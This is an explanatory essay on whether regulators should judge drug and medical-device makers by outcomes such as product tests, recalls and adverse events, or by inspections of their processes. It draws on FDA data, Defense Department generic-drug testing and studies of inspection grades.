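If auditors often can't tell which firms follow their procedures, regulators and buyers could look at results instead. On this view, they should count injuries or test the finished product, publish or penalise bad results, and let each firm choose its own methods. They would judge a bakery by whether its sandwiches contained *Listeria*, and would neither require a temperature log nor accept a perfect one as a defence.

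Firms judged by outcomes gain nothing from paperwork that doesn't make the product safer, and they can adopt a cheap method that no regulator has thought of. Buyers might also do much of the enforcement. *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (Ball, 2025) makes this case for generic drugs, the cheaper copies of medicines whose patents have expired. Two generics with the same design can come from very different factories, one with trained staff and good equipment and the other with neither. Buyers can't see the difference, so they choose on price, and manufacturers compete by cutting costs.

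Ball, an operations professor who spent 11 years as a manager at medical-product firms, wants a quality rating on every label. In his team's experiment, thousands of consumers and pharmacists preferred a five-star drug from India or China to a three-star drug from the United States or Canada. People would evidently use such a rating, although patients at a real pharmacy may not have a choice of manufacturer.

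### The dispute over generic drugs

Generics make up about 90% of US prescriptions. The FDA inspects the factories but leaves most drug testing to the manufacturers. In 2025 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica found that the agency had reported fewer than 650 tests under its quality surveillance programme since 2018, including some on brand-name drugs and ingredients. About 94% passed. The agency reported just over 50 tests for 2024. By contrast, companies that send drugs from India or China to the European Union must have every batch tested in an EU laboratory.

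ProPublica then paid for its own tests of 11 samples of three common generics: the antidepressant bupropion, the heart drug metoprolol and the cholesterol drug atorvastatin. Most passed, but one version of bupropion and one of metoprolol dissolved more slowly than the brand-name drug, which could leave patients with too little medicine in their blood. The samples came from readers, employees and the testing laboratory, so they don't represent the market. Even if the reporters had drawn them at random, two irregular samples out of 11 would be consistent with a true rate of irregular samples anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

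The slow bupropion came from a factory run by the Indian company Intas. In 2023 the FDA barred two Intas factories from shipping drugs to the United States, partly because workers had manipulated test records to hide bad results. The FDA exempted the company's bupropion from the ban, as it does with some drugs to avoid shortages, and has since reported testing it once, with a passing result. Intas says that its bupropion is safe and equivalent to the brand, and that it no longer makes the drug for the US market. In this case the inspectors' findings were a better warning than the FDA's one product test.

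The largest set of independent results comes from the US Defense Department. Military doctors had worried that some generics weren't working properly, and in 2023 the department arranged for Valisure, a private laboratory in Connecticut, to test the medicines it considers most essential. The project covers more than 40 drugs in roughly 2,000 versions. Early results put 10–15% of these versions at high risk, meaning they contained elevated levels of contaminants, had the wrong dose or dissolved differently from better versions.

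Results published in 2026 are at the top of that range. Schulman and Kellermann, in *Substandard Generic Drugs*, report scores for 228 products, of which a panel of experts rated 72.8% green (no quality concerns), 11.8% yellow (some concerns) and 15.4% red (major concerns). The share of red ratings varied widely between medicines:

| Medicine | Products tested | Rated red | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
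| Tacrolimus (prevents transplant rejection) | 12 | 4 | Dissolves too fast |
| Atorvastatin | 19 | 5 | Lead, arsenic, lithium |
| Bupropion | 26 | 5 | Dissolves too fast |
| Metoprolol | 18 | 2 | Dissolves too slowly |
| Vancomycin (antibiotic) | 21 | 1 | Arsenic |
| Magnesium sulfate | 7 | 0 | None |
| All 13 medicines | 228 | 35 | |

*Independent Testing of DoW Essential Medicines to Protect the Warfighter* (Light, 2026) presents results for the first 21 of 42 drugs, based on 851 manufacturing lots. Many ratings were red, but most of the market had green-rated products, so a buyer who knew the scores could usually avoid the red ones. Schulman and Kellermann say that good generics often cost about the same as poor ones.

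The panel scored each product on carcinogens, toxic elements, bacterial toxins, dose and dissolution, and a drug can get a red rating while staying within legal limits. The Defense Department's 15% and the FDA's 6% failure rate can therefore both be accurate. Clark (2026) argued in Senate testimony that buyers should prefer the cleaner of two products even when both are legal.

The FDA's 6% figure is also not an estimate of how many drugs on the market are bad, because the agency chooses samples partly on suspicion, and that choice can change the figure substantially. PharmaNewsIntelligence's *FDA Announces That 35% of Drug Samples Were Non-Compliant* reports that in a broader count that included hand sanitisers, the failing share rose from 16% to 35% between fiscal years 2020 and 2021. The FDA attributed the rise to more testing of sanitisers and COVID-19 drugs.

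Valisure has a commercial interest in these findings. David Light, who presented the 2026 results, is its chief executive and owns part of it. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the Pentagon doesn't pay Valisure for the work, but the company sells drug testing to other buyers, and demand for its services should grow if people distrust generics. Valisure therefore has a reason to find too many problems, the opposite of the incentive for an auditor paid by the factory. The project guards against this by sending suspected reds to other laboratories for confirmation. That should catch many false alarms, but it won't catch a bad product that Valisure rated green.

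### What the FDA and the industry object to

Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's work on drug safety for many years, told ProPublica that the agency lacked the resources for more testing and that a "huge, huge majority" of drugs were fine. She did not think random testing was "an appropriate method for maintaining quality of the drug supply" and preferred training and better manufacturing.

Her argument is strong for rare defects, such as a contaminated vial, which a small sample will usually miss. But many of the faults in the Defense Department's results, such as lead in an ingredient or a tablet that dissolves too slowly, are likely to affect a whole batch, so testing a few tablets may reveal them.

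Cost may be a smaller obstacle than Woodcock suggests. At the University of Kentucky's hospital, the chemist Robert Lodder uses light to screen samples of the injectable drugs that arrive each morning. The screening costs less than 0.01% of the pharmacy's drug budget. He has screened about 350 medications since 2020. About 10% failed the first check, though he later cleared some of them, and he reported 20 to the FDA. Lodder thinks publishing such results would force weak manufacturers to improve, so testing might lead to the better manufacturing that Woodcock wants.

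False alarms are a more serious problem. AAM, the trade association for US generic manufacturers, warned in 2026 that broad testing of products nobody suspects would produce misleading results and divert attention from real problems. If ten of 1,000 products were bad, and a test caught all ten but also wrongly failed 2% of the good ones, about 20 good products would fail and two-thirds of the alarms would be false. A second laboratory with the same error rate would clear nearly all of those 20 if its errors were independent of the first laboratory's, but far fewer if both used the same flawed method.

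In a December 2022 letter, FDA inspectors listed "methodological deficiencies" in Valisure's testing, which according to Esposito (2023) included a failure to document how accurate and reproducible the tests were. Valisure had told the inspectors that rules for drug manufacturers don't apply to it and that its methods are accurate and reliable. *Valisure's Message To The FDA*, in Pink Sheet, reports that the FDA also told an industry meeting that screening with poor methods is worse than pointless. Yet Valisure has found real problems that the existing system missed. Eglovitch (2022), in *FDA chides Valisure for DSCSA, analytical testing issues*, notes that the laboratory played a role in recalls of widely used blood-pressure, heartburn and diabetes drugs over possible carcinogens.

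Two laboratories can also disagree because they measure different things. In 2024 Valisure reported that some acne treatments, when heated, could produce more than 800 times the FDA's limit for benzene, a carcinogen, according to MedShadow's *Is Benzoyl Peroxide Still Safe?*. The FDA (2025) then tested 95 such products, found undetectable or extremely low levels in more than 90% of them, and concluded that only a limited number needed a recall. Someone has to decide whether to count benzene that forms when a tube is left in a hot car, and that decision can affect the safety verdict more than the chemistry does.

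When Defense Department officers met the FDA in June 2023 to discuss their plan, an FDA official said that the military's concerns could "undermine confidence in the drug supply". In a later memo, the agency cited its own 2020 study of more than 250 hard-to-make drugs, which had found no problems. That study measured dose and dissolution but did not test for contaminants, the main concern for eight of the 13 medicines in the Defense Department's results. A false alarm could harm patients by leading them to stop taking a good drug, which is a reason to confirm results before publishing them but not a reason to avoid testing.

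In June 2026 two senior FDA officials were still defending the agency's approach, writing in *Ensuring Quality and Access* (FDA, 2026) that anecdotes about generics can leave out the FDA's oversight of them. In November the agency announced that it would test more drugs, buying them from pharmacies and wholesalers. Roy (2026), in *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*, reports that the agency did not say how many drugs it would test, how often, or what would happen to the manufacturers of bad drugs besides having the results published. In early December NCPA, a pharmacists' association, was still asking how much notice pharmacies and wholesalers would get (*Unanswered questions on FDA sampling program*, 2026). Notice should matter less here than in an audit, because a pharmacy can't improve a tablet that a factory has already made.

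### Why a careful firm may recall more

Counting recalls, which are already public, would spare regulators the cost of testing, but it can make a careful firm look worse than a careless one. A recall happens only if a product is defective, someone discovers the defect and, in most cases, the firm decides to act. Suppose a careful firm makes ten defective batches, finds eight and recalls all eight, while a careless firm makes 20, finds six and recalls three. The careful firm made half as many defective batches but has more than twice as many recalls.

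The Indian company Sun Pharma recalled its bupropion at least six times from 2016 onwards because the tablets weren't dissolving correctly. Douglas Throckmorton, a former FDA official, told ProPublica that such recalls could be a sign that a manufacturer is monitoring its products properly. But FDA inspectors had repeatedly found dirty equipment at the factory, and bacteria and metal particles in its injectable drugs. In December 2022 the agency banned the factory from shipping most of its drugs to the United States. The recalls could have reflected good monitoring, bad manufacturing or both, and the inspections helped to show that manufacturing was a problem.

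Ball, who studied managers' discretion in drug recalls (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018), told the Senate that firms have some choice over whether to recall. Who sits on the board seems to affect that choice. Wowak and colleagues (2021) found that, compared with companies with all-male boards, medical-product companies with women on their boards recalled the most dangerous products sooner and made more recalls for minor defects. A regulator that ranked firms by their number of recalls could penalise cautious boards, and would give managers a reason to look less hard for defects. Recalls for life-threatening defects are probably a fairer measure, since managers have less room to decide against them.

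### Adverse events without a denominator

To compare generics by country of manufacture, Ball's team instead used reports of serious adverse events, because people outside the firm start them. But the FDA's database of these reports does not show how many people took each drug. If 3 million people took a drug with 300 reports and 200,000 took a drug with 60, the second drug has fewer reports but three times as many per patient.

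Even if we knew the number of patients, the reports would not give a reliable event rate. AAM points out that the database contains duplicate and incomplete reports, and that firms must report an event whether or not the drug caused it. The patient's disease or another medicine may be responsible. People also report more when a drug has been in the news. The FDA itself says that nobody can use the reports to estimate how often an event occurs.

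Ball accepts that the data are imperfect but argues that random errors would have hidden a difference between countries rather than created one. This is a good reply to the complaint about duplicates, if duplicates are equally common for every manufacturer. But it doesn't address errors that are more common for one group. For example, if news stories about Indian factories made patients more likely to report problems with Indian drugs, those drugs would look worse even if they were equally safe.

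### Harm that nobody traces

Many harmed patients are never counted. A person whose antidepressant dissolves too slowly may stay depressed, and both doctor and patient are likely to blame the illness. Even when people suspect the drug, proof can take years. In 2007 Joe Graedon, a pharmacologist and campaigner, urged the FDA to investigate a version of bupropion sold by Teva, and in 2012 the agency announced that it was not equivalent to the brand. According to Light, the FDA took longer with tacrolimus, receiving concerns about one manufacturer's version in 2012 and establishing only in 2023 that it was not equivalent.

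Penalties work badly when investigators miss most of the harm. For example, a careless factory might cause $10 million of harm a year that it could prevent for $3 million. If investigators trace a tenth of the harm and the firm pays for only that tenth, it pays $1 million a year and saves $2 million by doing nothing. The penalty would have to be more than three times the traced harm for prevention to be cheaper. When disasters happen only once in several decades, even a badly run plant usually has no harm to count.

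### Leaking houses and cheating cars

New Zealand shows what can happen when a rule requires a result that nobody checks in time. Under a 1991 law, the country replaced many detailed building requirements with a code that stated how buildings should perform. Walls had to keep out damaging water, for example, but builders could choose how. In the following years, many used smooth plaster-like cladding with no drainage gap behind it, over timber frames without preservative. Water got in through small cracks and couldn't get out, and the frames rotted inside the walls.

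In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. Many of the building companies no longer existed by the time owners found the damage, so councils and owners paid much of the bill. In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May blamed weak accountability. Officials and private certifiers had to approve each house long before anyone could know whether it would stay dry, so in practice they judged plans and materials. The decision to allow untreated timber made the damage worse, so the outcome-based code was not the only cause.

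Regulators measured emissions from Volkswagen's diesel cars, but the company could tell when they were doing it. US law limited emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and regulators checked cars in a laboratory using a standard driving pattern. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by attaching portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

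In *The Law of the Test* (2017), Coglianese and Nash treat the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a general weakness in outcome-based rules, which is that a firm has to pass the test rather than achieve its purpose. Makers of diesel truck engines had done something similar in the 1990s. An outcome test can therefore fail in the same way as an audit if the firm knows in advance what the examiner will check. It is harder for firms to prepare for road tests, or for tests of drugs bought from ordinary pharmacies.

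### Combining imperfect measures

Supporters can reply that no single measure has to be reliable if regulators use several with different weaknesses. The FDA accepts this in principle. Its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* states that no single tool can assure quality, but that a combination can make monitoring the market feasible. Laboratory tests don't depend on a manager's willingness to recall a drug. They may also reveal a weak antidepressant that patients never reported, while adverse event reports may reveal a rare contaminant that a small test sample missed.

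Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. The audit in the example of the thousand plants flagged 60% of the plants that would have a serious recall and 20% of the rest. With three measures of that quality whose errors are independent, the risk at a plant rises with each one that flags it:

| Result | Risk of a serious recall |
|---|---|
| No measures taken | 5% |
| One measure taken, and it flags the plant | 14% |
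| Two taken, and both flag it | 32% |
| Three taken, and all flag it | 59% |

The gain shrinks when the measures share errors. If news of a recall prompts more patients to report side effects, the extra reports add little new information. A regulator that waited for all three flags would miss about 39 of the 50 plants that were going to fail. It would do better to look closely at any plant with one flag and save its strongest actions for those with several.

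Advocates of more outcome data mostly want to use it alongside inspections. Schulman and Kellermann suggest that the FDA use test results to decide which factories to inspect first, and they recommend a scoring system that combines test results with a manufacturer's regulatory record. Ball proposes basing his star ratings on data such as the FDA's risk scores for factories. Those scores include each factory's compliance history, so the stars would partly measure process, and their value to patients would depend on how well inspections predict failures.

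## Medical devices: plant inspections and recalls

In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), Ball, Siemsen and Shah studied seven years of FDA inspection grades for factories that make medical devices, such as pacemakers and ventilators. Factories with good grades later had fewer recalls, but the grades reliably predicted recalls only when the investigator was new to the factory.

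### What investigators examine

A device inspection covers a firm's whole quality system, from product design to complaint handling. Under the FDA's current manual, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), investigators look at six areas: design, production, purchasing, control of changes, management oversight, and how the firm measures and fixes problems. They also check whether the firm meets legal duties such as reporting injuries to the FDA. At a plant with an acceptable record, they may examine as little as one topic in each area. They choose the topics after reading injury reports, complaints and the firm's risk files. At a plant with no inspection history, they cover a longer, fixed list of topics.

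Not all inspection findings have an obvious connection to safety. Ball, Siemsen and Shah's online appendix reproduces several findings with the firms' details removed. One firm had not properly validated a test it used to accept or reject assemblies, so faulty devices might have left the factory. Another had changed its rules for suppliers that refuse to be audited but had not opened the file its own procedure required for such a change, a lapse that may not have affected any device.

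The FDA gives device plants the same three grades as drug plants. Under the 2026 manual, a plant gets Official Action Indicated for serious, widespread or repeated failings that have put patients at significant risk or may do so. Plants typically get Voluntary Action Indicated if their failings are unlikely to lead to defective devices. At the time of Ball's study, missing documents could be enough for the worst grade. The FDA's *Regulatory/Administrative Follow-Up*, part of an earlier manual, gives the example of a plant with no procedure for corrective and preventive action.

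Inspections are a poor check on whether a device's design is safe. For devices that need the FDA's strictest product review, investigators may cite a firm for failing to follow its design procedures. If they have doubts about the design itself, they must not record them on the inspection form and must instead send them to the staff who review the product.

The 2026 manual accompanied a change in US regulations, which since 2 February 2026 have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. According to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, the new requirements are substantially similar to the old ones. But investigators can now read a firm's internal audits, audits of suppliers and management reviews, which the old rules let firms withhold.

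An ISO 13485 certificate does not exempt a plant from FDA inspection. But if a plant enrolls in the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a voluntary scheme of yearly third-party audits, the FDA accepts those audits in place of its routine inspections and generally inspects the plant only if something goes wrong.

### How well grades predicted recalls

Ball, Siemsen and Shah gathered 4,767 inspection results and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants between 2000 and 2006. They analysed them with a Cox model, a standard method for studying how long it takes for an event to happen. Each time a plant has a recall, the model compares it with the other plants that could have had one at the same point after their last inspection, and estimates which characteristics made a recall more likely. Because some plants had many recalls, and one had 92, they used a version for recurrent events, which puts a plant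 back into the comparison after each recall.

They adjusted for factors including the type of inspection, the number and type of products the plant made, and its recalls over the previous three years, since a grade can partly reflect past recalls.

When an investigator was visiting a plant for the first time, a good grade predicted a 31% lower risk of recall than a bad grade, according to Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017), an account from Ball's university. If 100 plants with bad grades had 22 recalls in a year, 100 otherwise similar plants with good grades would have about 15.

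The result held in several versions of the analysis. In the online appendix, plants graded No Action Indicated had a recall rate 27% below that of plants graded Official Action Indicated when the analysis included every inspection and recall. The gap was 26% for routine inspections alone, 39% for compliance inspections alone, and 36% when the researchers adjusted for differences between individual investigators. Plants graded Voluntary Action Indicated fell in between, with a recall rate 21% below that of plants graded Official Action Indicated in the full analysis.

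This is evidence against the strongest sceptical claim, that process checks contain no information about safety. But the grades predicted much less than the audit in the thousand-plant example, where flagged plants had five times the risk. A 31% reduction means that badly graded plants have only about 1.45 times the recall rate of well-graded ones. About 16% of the study's records had the worst grade, 39% the middle grade and 45% the best. With those shares and the gaps of 21% and 27%, about 80% of recalls would still come from plants the FDA had found acceptable.

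The analysis also included a separate term for each firm, so the estimates mostly reflect differences between plants of the same firm, or between one plant's better and worse periods. They help a regulator decide which plant to inspect next more than they help a hospital choose between two manufacturers.

Of these 2,863 recalls, 80 were Class I, the FDA's category for defects that could cause serious injury or death, 2,151 were Class II, and 632 were Class III, the least serious. The link between grades and recalls held for Class II, but there were too few Class I recalls to show much about the most dangerous defects.

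### When the same investigator returns

Ball and colleagues found no statistical relationship between later recalls and the grade an investigator gave on a second visit to the same plant. This could be because there were fewer second visits to study. But they also found that the gap in later recalls between plants with good and bad grades narrowed as an investigator made more visits to the same plant, by more than chance would easily explain.

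They also found that recalls became more common after repeat visits whatever grade the plant received:

| Investigator's visit to the plant | Number of inspections | Recall hazard compared with first visit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,197 | |
| Second | 1,285 | 21% higher |
| Third | 171 | 57% higher |

The 57% figure is much less certain than the 21% figure because there were so few third visits.

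Siemsen suggested that plant managers and a returning investigator become familiar with each other, which allows the plant to relax its standards. Ball's article in The Conversation, *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*, put more weight on investigators becoming complacent. In Siemsen's explanation the devices get worse, whereas in Ball's the investigator misses faults that were already there.

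The appendix offers little evidence that complacency makes investigators more lenient. Returning investigators gave the worst grade about as often as new ones, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest change. They may have kept finding violations but missed the ones that mattered. Experience at other plants didn't noticeably change how well an investigator's grades predicted recalls, so the problem seems to come from knowing a particular plant rather than from long service.

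### Familiar investigators or troubled plants?

The FDA did not assign investigators at random, so plants inspected three times by the same person may have been different from the start. For example, if the FDA tended to send investigators back to plants where they had found something worrying, recalls would be more common after repeat visits even if the investigator's familiarity with the plant did no harm.

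Ball and colleagues tested whether the FDA was sending investigators back to plants with bad records. A plant's recent recalls and previous grade made almost no difference to whether the same investigator returned, which makes this explanation less likely. Plants making the highest-risk devices did get the same investigator back more often, but the main analysis adjusts for device type. The tests can't rule out unrecorded reasons for a repeat visit, such as a tip-off or an investigator's private suspicion.

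The order of visits also seemed to matter. In 73% of repeat visits, the investigator had also done the plant's previous inspection, and recalls rose with this kind of experience. When an investigator returned after a colleague had inspected the plant in between, the recall rate was about 40% lower. The data fit two explanations. The colleague's visit may keep the plant alert, or the FDA may keep one investigator on a plant until a problem is fixed and then go back to sharing the work.

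Repeat visits might also lead to more recalls because an investigator who knows a plant may notice a defect that a newcomer would miss and press the firm to act. Ball told his university that recalls are a more objective measure than violations because they are "hard to manipulate". But managers decide on nearly all recalls. None of the checks in the appendix excludes recalls that the inspections prompted or accounts for repairs that followed a bad grade.

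The researchers proposed that the FDA never send an investigator to the same plant twice. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a release from the journal's publisher, estimates that this would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, and add $800,000 in travel costs. The estimate assumes that familiarity causes the extra recalls, and it looks high even if that is true. Repeat visits made up a third of inspections. If the revisited plants were otherwise typical, bringing their recall rate down to the first-visit level would prevent roughly 8% of all recalls. For a 20% reduction, revisited plants, especially those with three or more visits, would have to account for far more than their share of recalls.

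Rotation could still be worth trying at that price. The FDA could randomly choose which plants get a new investigator and then compare their recalls with those of the other plants. This would show whether familiarity was the cause. The study's data end in 2006, two decades before the current manual, so a trial would also show whether the pattern still exists.

### Recalls of devices that passed product review

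Before selling a high-risk device, a firm must persuade the FDA that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) examines whether facts known before approval predict later recalls. According to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026), the study followed 193 devices approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 68 (35.2%) had undergone a serious recall, and 20 had undergone at least one Class I recall. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, while the main trials had typically followed patients for six to nine months.

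Few characteristics predicted serious recalls. These affected 46.7% of devices that support or sustain life and 30.1% of the rest. They also affected 40.0% of devices for which the FDA had required a further study after approval, compared with 22.6% of devices for which it had not. The FDA may require such studies when reviewers still have doubts, and if so, those doubts had some predictive value. Class I recalls were more common among heart devices and varied with the design of the main trial. Mooghali and colleagues found no other significant links.

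With only 193 devices, however, the study could have missed moderate effects. If half the devices shared some trait, their recall rate would have to differ from that of the other half by about 19 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

These results concern the review of products, not the compliance of plants. Mooghali and colleagues compared devices by type, trials and FDA decisions, and did not use the grades of the factories that made them. A weak link between trial design and recalls is therefore not evidence about whether badly run factories have more recalls than well-run ones.

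Problems with design or the selection of materials and components caused 37.2% of the recalls, and problems with controlling the production process caused 18.6%. An investigator who looked only at production would have little chance of predicting most of these recalls. Checking whether a firm follows its design procedures might help predict some of them, but a firm can follow every procedure and still choose a bad design.

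Comparing recalls across types of product review is also misleading, because riskier devices get stricter reviews. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found that, among 28,556 devices, those with full premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of those that went through a lighter review, which mainly requires similarity to an existing device. Strict review is unlikely to make devices more dangerous. Devices that went through the lighter review still made up 97% of those recalled, because there were far more of them.

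*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that recalls of AI-enabled devices mostly involved products without clinical validation. This finding alone does not show that validation predicts fewer recalls, because devices that were never recalled may have lacked validation just as often.

### Judging the firm instead of the violation

The FDA has also tried to measure more than compliance. Its Case for Quality initiative, which began in 2011, encourages device makers to do more than the law requires. In the initiative's voluntary improvement programme, outside appraisers rate how mature a site's practices are and look for ways to improve them, instead of listing violations. In return, the FDA eases some of its routine oversight.

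A maturity rating could distinguish an excellent plant from one that barely passes, which a compliance grade can't do. But firms choose whether to take part, and well-run firms have less to fear from an appraisal, so a low recall rate among participants would not show that appraisals made devices safer. A better test of prediction would compare later recalls at high-rated and low-rated sites that make similar products.

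The FDA's Software Precertification Pilot was meant to test whether the agency could assess a developer of medical software once and then ask for less evidence about each product. The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains that software firms update their products much faster than makers of physical devices, and that the legal framework dates from 1976. The pilot began in 2017 with nine firms. Asking ten or more for the same information would have required separate government approval.

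FDA staff assessed each firm's leadership, risk management, testing, how it handled changes, and other practices. They also collected 250 possible performance measures and sorted them into nine groups, including complaints, defects, security and "rollbacks", in which a firm withdraws a software update. They learned more from measuring how well a firm's processes worked over time than from reading its procedures, as the audit sceptics would have expected.

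The FDA next tested whether an appraisal could replace part of an ordinary product review. Staff replaced some of the usual software documents in past applications with a summary of the appraisal. Brief summaries raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. The FDA concluded that reviewers needed either a full report or a simple statement that the firm was precertified, which they would accept without further review. Staff also prepared mock applications to compare with real ones under review, but few suitable products were available. The early appraisals had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support decisions.

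The FDA ended the pilot in 2022, concluding that the approach was impractical under existing law. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* notes that at least one expert had warned the agency early on that it lacked the necessary authority. The FDA also found that appraising a firm could not replace checks on clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products, and that it needed more work to identify even low-risk products for which an appraisal alone would be enough. A developer with excellent processes can still build a diagnostic tool that gives wrong answers for some patients, and reviewers have to examine the tool to find those errors.

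The agency still thought a future system could use appraisals to shorten product reviews. One of the pilot's stated premises was that using appropriate development processes consistently and rigorously results in safe software. The pilot's tests compared appraisals with product applications, not with later injuries or recalls, so they could not show whether that premise was true.

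## Medicines: factory inspections, recalls and patient harm

The FDA has compared its inspection grades for drug factories with recalls. It converts a factory's grades from the previous ten years into a site inspection score from 0 to 10, with higher scores for better compliance. The score gives more weight to recent inspections, according to the FDA's report for fiscal 2020, and includes inspections by European regulators whose reports the agency accepts.

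### Inspection scores and recalls

According to the FDA's *Fiscal Year 2022 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* (2023), factories with more than one recall event in the year to September 2022 had a median score of 4.96, compared with 7.00 for factories with one or none. In the fiscal 2020 report, the average score for factories that recalled anything that year was also below the average for all factories, which was 7.3.

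These comparisons don't adjust for differences between factories. A factory that makes tablets, creams and injections has more for an investigator to fault, and more products to recall, than one that makes a single cream. When the FDA trained a machine-learning model to predict scores, factories that made many types of product tended to score lower. But factories that made more drugs under approved applications tended to score higher, so adjusting for size could shrink or widen the gap.

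The order of events is also unclear, because each score seems to cover ten years that include the year of the recalls. A recall may have led to the inspection that lowered the score, or an inspection may have led to the recall. According to the FDA's *Fiscal Year 2023 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* (2024), firms recalled 674 products that year, and 84 of them came from two factories where inspectors had found data integrity problems. Such findings would normally also lead to a poor grade, so one inspection could both lower a factory's score and add to its recalls.

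The FDA looked more closely at timing in its fiscal 2021 report, which covered 1,220 recall events and 5,609 inspections over five years. Class I recalls, the most serious kind, were more likely to be associated with the worst inspection grade, or with a worst grade that the FDA later softened to Voluntary Action Indicated because the factory had resolved its violations. This is useful evidence because the device study had too few Class I recalls to show much, but the FDA did not publish the size of the association. Much of the rise in Class I recalls at the time came from methanol in hand sanitiser, which many inexperienced firms had started making during the pandemic, so the result may not hold for prescription drugs.

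Reports of defective products are another outcome measure, and in the FDA's model, factories with fewer of them tended to have higher scores. Drugs that act on the immune system were an exception. They had the most defect reports of any category in fiscal 2020, yet their factories scored an average of 7.8, above the norm. Many of these drugs come in a device such as an autoinjector, which drug inspections don't usually cover. Firms also differ in how much they report. Of the 1,143 factories that had to alert the FDA to serious defects in their approved drugs, 49% sent no alerts in four years. The FDA regards sending alerts as a sign of a healthy quality system, so a factory that sends none may have excellent products or may not be looking for defects.

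The FDA did not repeat the comparison of scores and recalls in its fiscal 2023 report, where it cautioned that a grade does not directly measure whether a drug meets its specifications. Its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality FY2025* also omits the comparison and gives only the grades. Of 1,309 inspections, 22% ended in No Action Indicated, 60% in Voluntary Action Indicated and 18% in Official Action Indicated.

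That 18% can't be compared directly with the fiscal 2023 figure, when 94% of factories had an acceptable grade. The 94% is based on the latest grade of every factory with an inspection on record, while the 18% covers a single year's inspections, which the FDA aims at factories that look risky. The single-year figure can change a lot when the FDA changes which factories it inspects. *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) describes a study by the economist Emily Cuddy and colleagues of inspections before and during the pandemic. The share of inspections with the worst grade was 14% in the United States and 9% abroad in 2019, and it had doubled in both places by 2021. Cuddy's team thought this was probably because the FDA had become more selective. The factories it inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a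 history of objectionable conditions as those it did not inspect.

### Recalls after a clean inspection

Journalists worked backward through the same records, from recalls to the last inspection. Kaiser Health News' *When Medicine Makes Patients Sicker* found that between the start of 2013 and October 2018, 65 factories recalled nearly 300 products within 12 months of passing an FDA inspection. The recalls included nearly 12,000 boxes of the painkiller naproxen that actually contained ibuprofen.

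A PharmaTech factory in Florida passed an FDA inspection in March 2016 with no citations. A month earlier, a children's hospital in Houston had diagnosed three infections with *Burkholderia cepacia*, a rare bacterium, in one week. Hospital staff eventually matched the strain to a liquid stool softener that PharmaTech made. The FDA then spent 36 days at the factory and found the bacterium in water that went into its liquid products. The agency concluded that the contamination had begun in 2015, so it was present during the March inspection. Health officials linked the drug to 63 confirmed and 45 suspected serious infections in 12 states.

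Kaiser Health News's data don't include factories that passed inspection and recalled nothing, or show how often factories with bad grades had recalls. Without those comparisons, Dinesh Thakur, who exposed quality failures at the drug maker Ranbaxy, went too far when he told the news service that its data disproved the assumption that sound processes lead to good products.

The count and the gap in scores can both be accurate because so many factories pass. The 65 factories average about 11 a year. The FDA carried out 1,258 drug quality inspections in fiscal 2019. Suppose that 1,100 factories pass and 150 fail in a typical year. If 1% of those that pass have a recall in the next 12 months, that is 11 factories. If the rate is five times as high among those that fail, seven or eight of them have a recall, so most of the factories with recalls would still be ones that passed.

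The scores of factories with repeated recalls also overlap a great deal with those of other factories. In fiscal 2022, only 166 of 4,814 factories had any recall, so at least 4,648 had one recall event or none. If all of them had scores, about 2,300 scored 7.00 or lower, which would make a mediocre score far more common than repeated recalls.

Some of the recalls that Kaiser Health News counted may have happened because inspections worked. The FDA's study of timing found more Class II recalls in the 12 months after a routine inspection than at other times, whatever grade the inspection received. The agency says inspections reveal defective products or prompt firms to look for them. Other recalls may have had causes outside the factory. The FDA told Kaiser Health News that not all recalls result from poor manufacturing, and in fiscal 2022 two events involving bad storage temperatures accounted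 for 230 of the 912 recalled products. Neither explanation fits PharmaTech, where a hospital found the problem and the factory was the source.

Kaiser Health News also identified 70 factories that the FDA had cited at least four times in ten years for the same violation. More than a third of them had issued a recall at some point. The share among all factories is probably lower, since only about 3% had a recall in fiscal 2022 and some factories have recalls year after year. But inspectors may visit a factory often because it is large or makes risky products, and frequent visits give them more chances to cite it repeatedly.

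### Generic drugs from India and the United States

*Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (Noh, Gray and colleagues, 2025) used adverse event reports instead of recalls to compare 2,443 generics made in different countries. According to *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*, an article on the study, 1,284 came from emerging economies, 93% of them from India, and the other 1,159 were equivalents from advanced economies. ScienceAlert reported that drugs made in India had 54% more reports of serious adverse events, such as hospitalisation, disability and death, than those made in the United States.

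The team matched the drugs exactly on active ingredient, dosage form and route of administration, so that, for example, an Indian tablet was compared with an American tablet of the same drug. The matching matters because a cancer drug will produce more serious adverse events than an allergy pill, however well its maker runs the factory. Ball, a co-author, argues that if two drugs with equivalent designs have different results, manufacturing is the most reasonable explanation.

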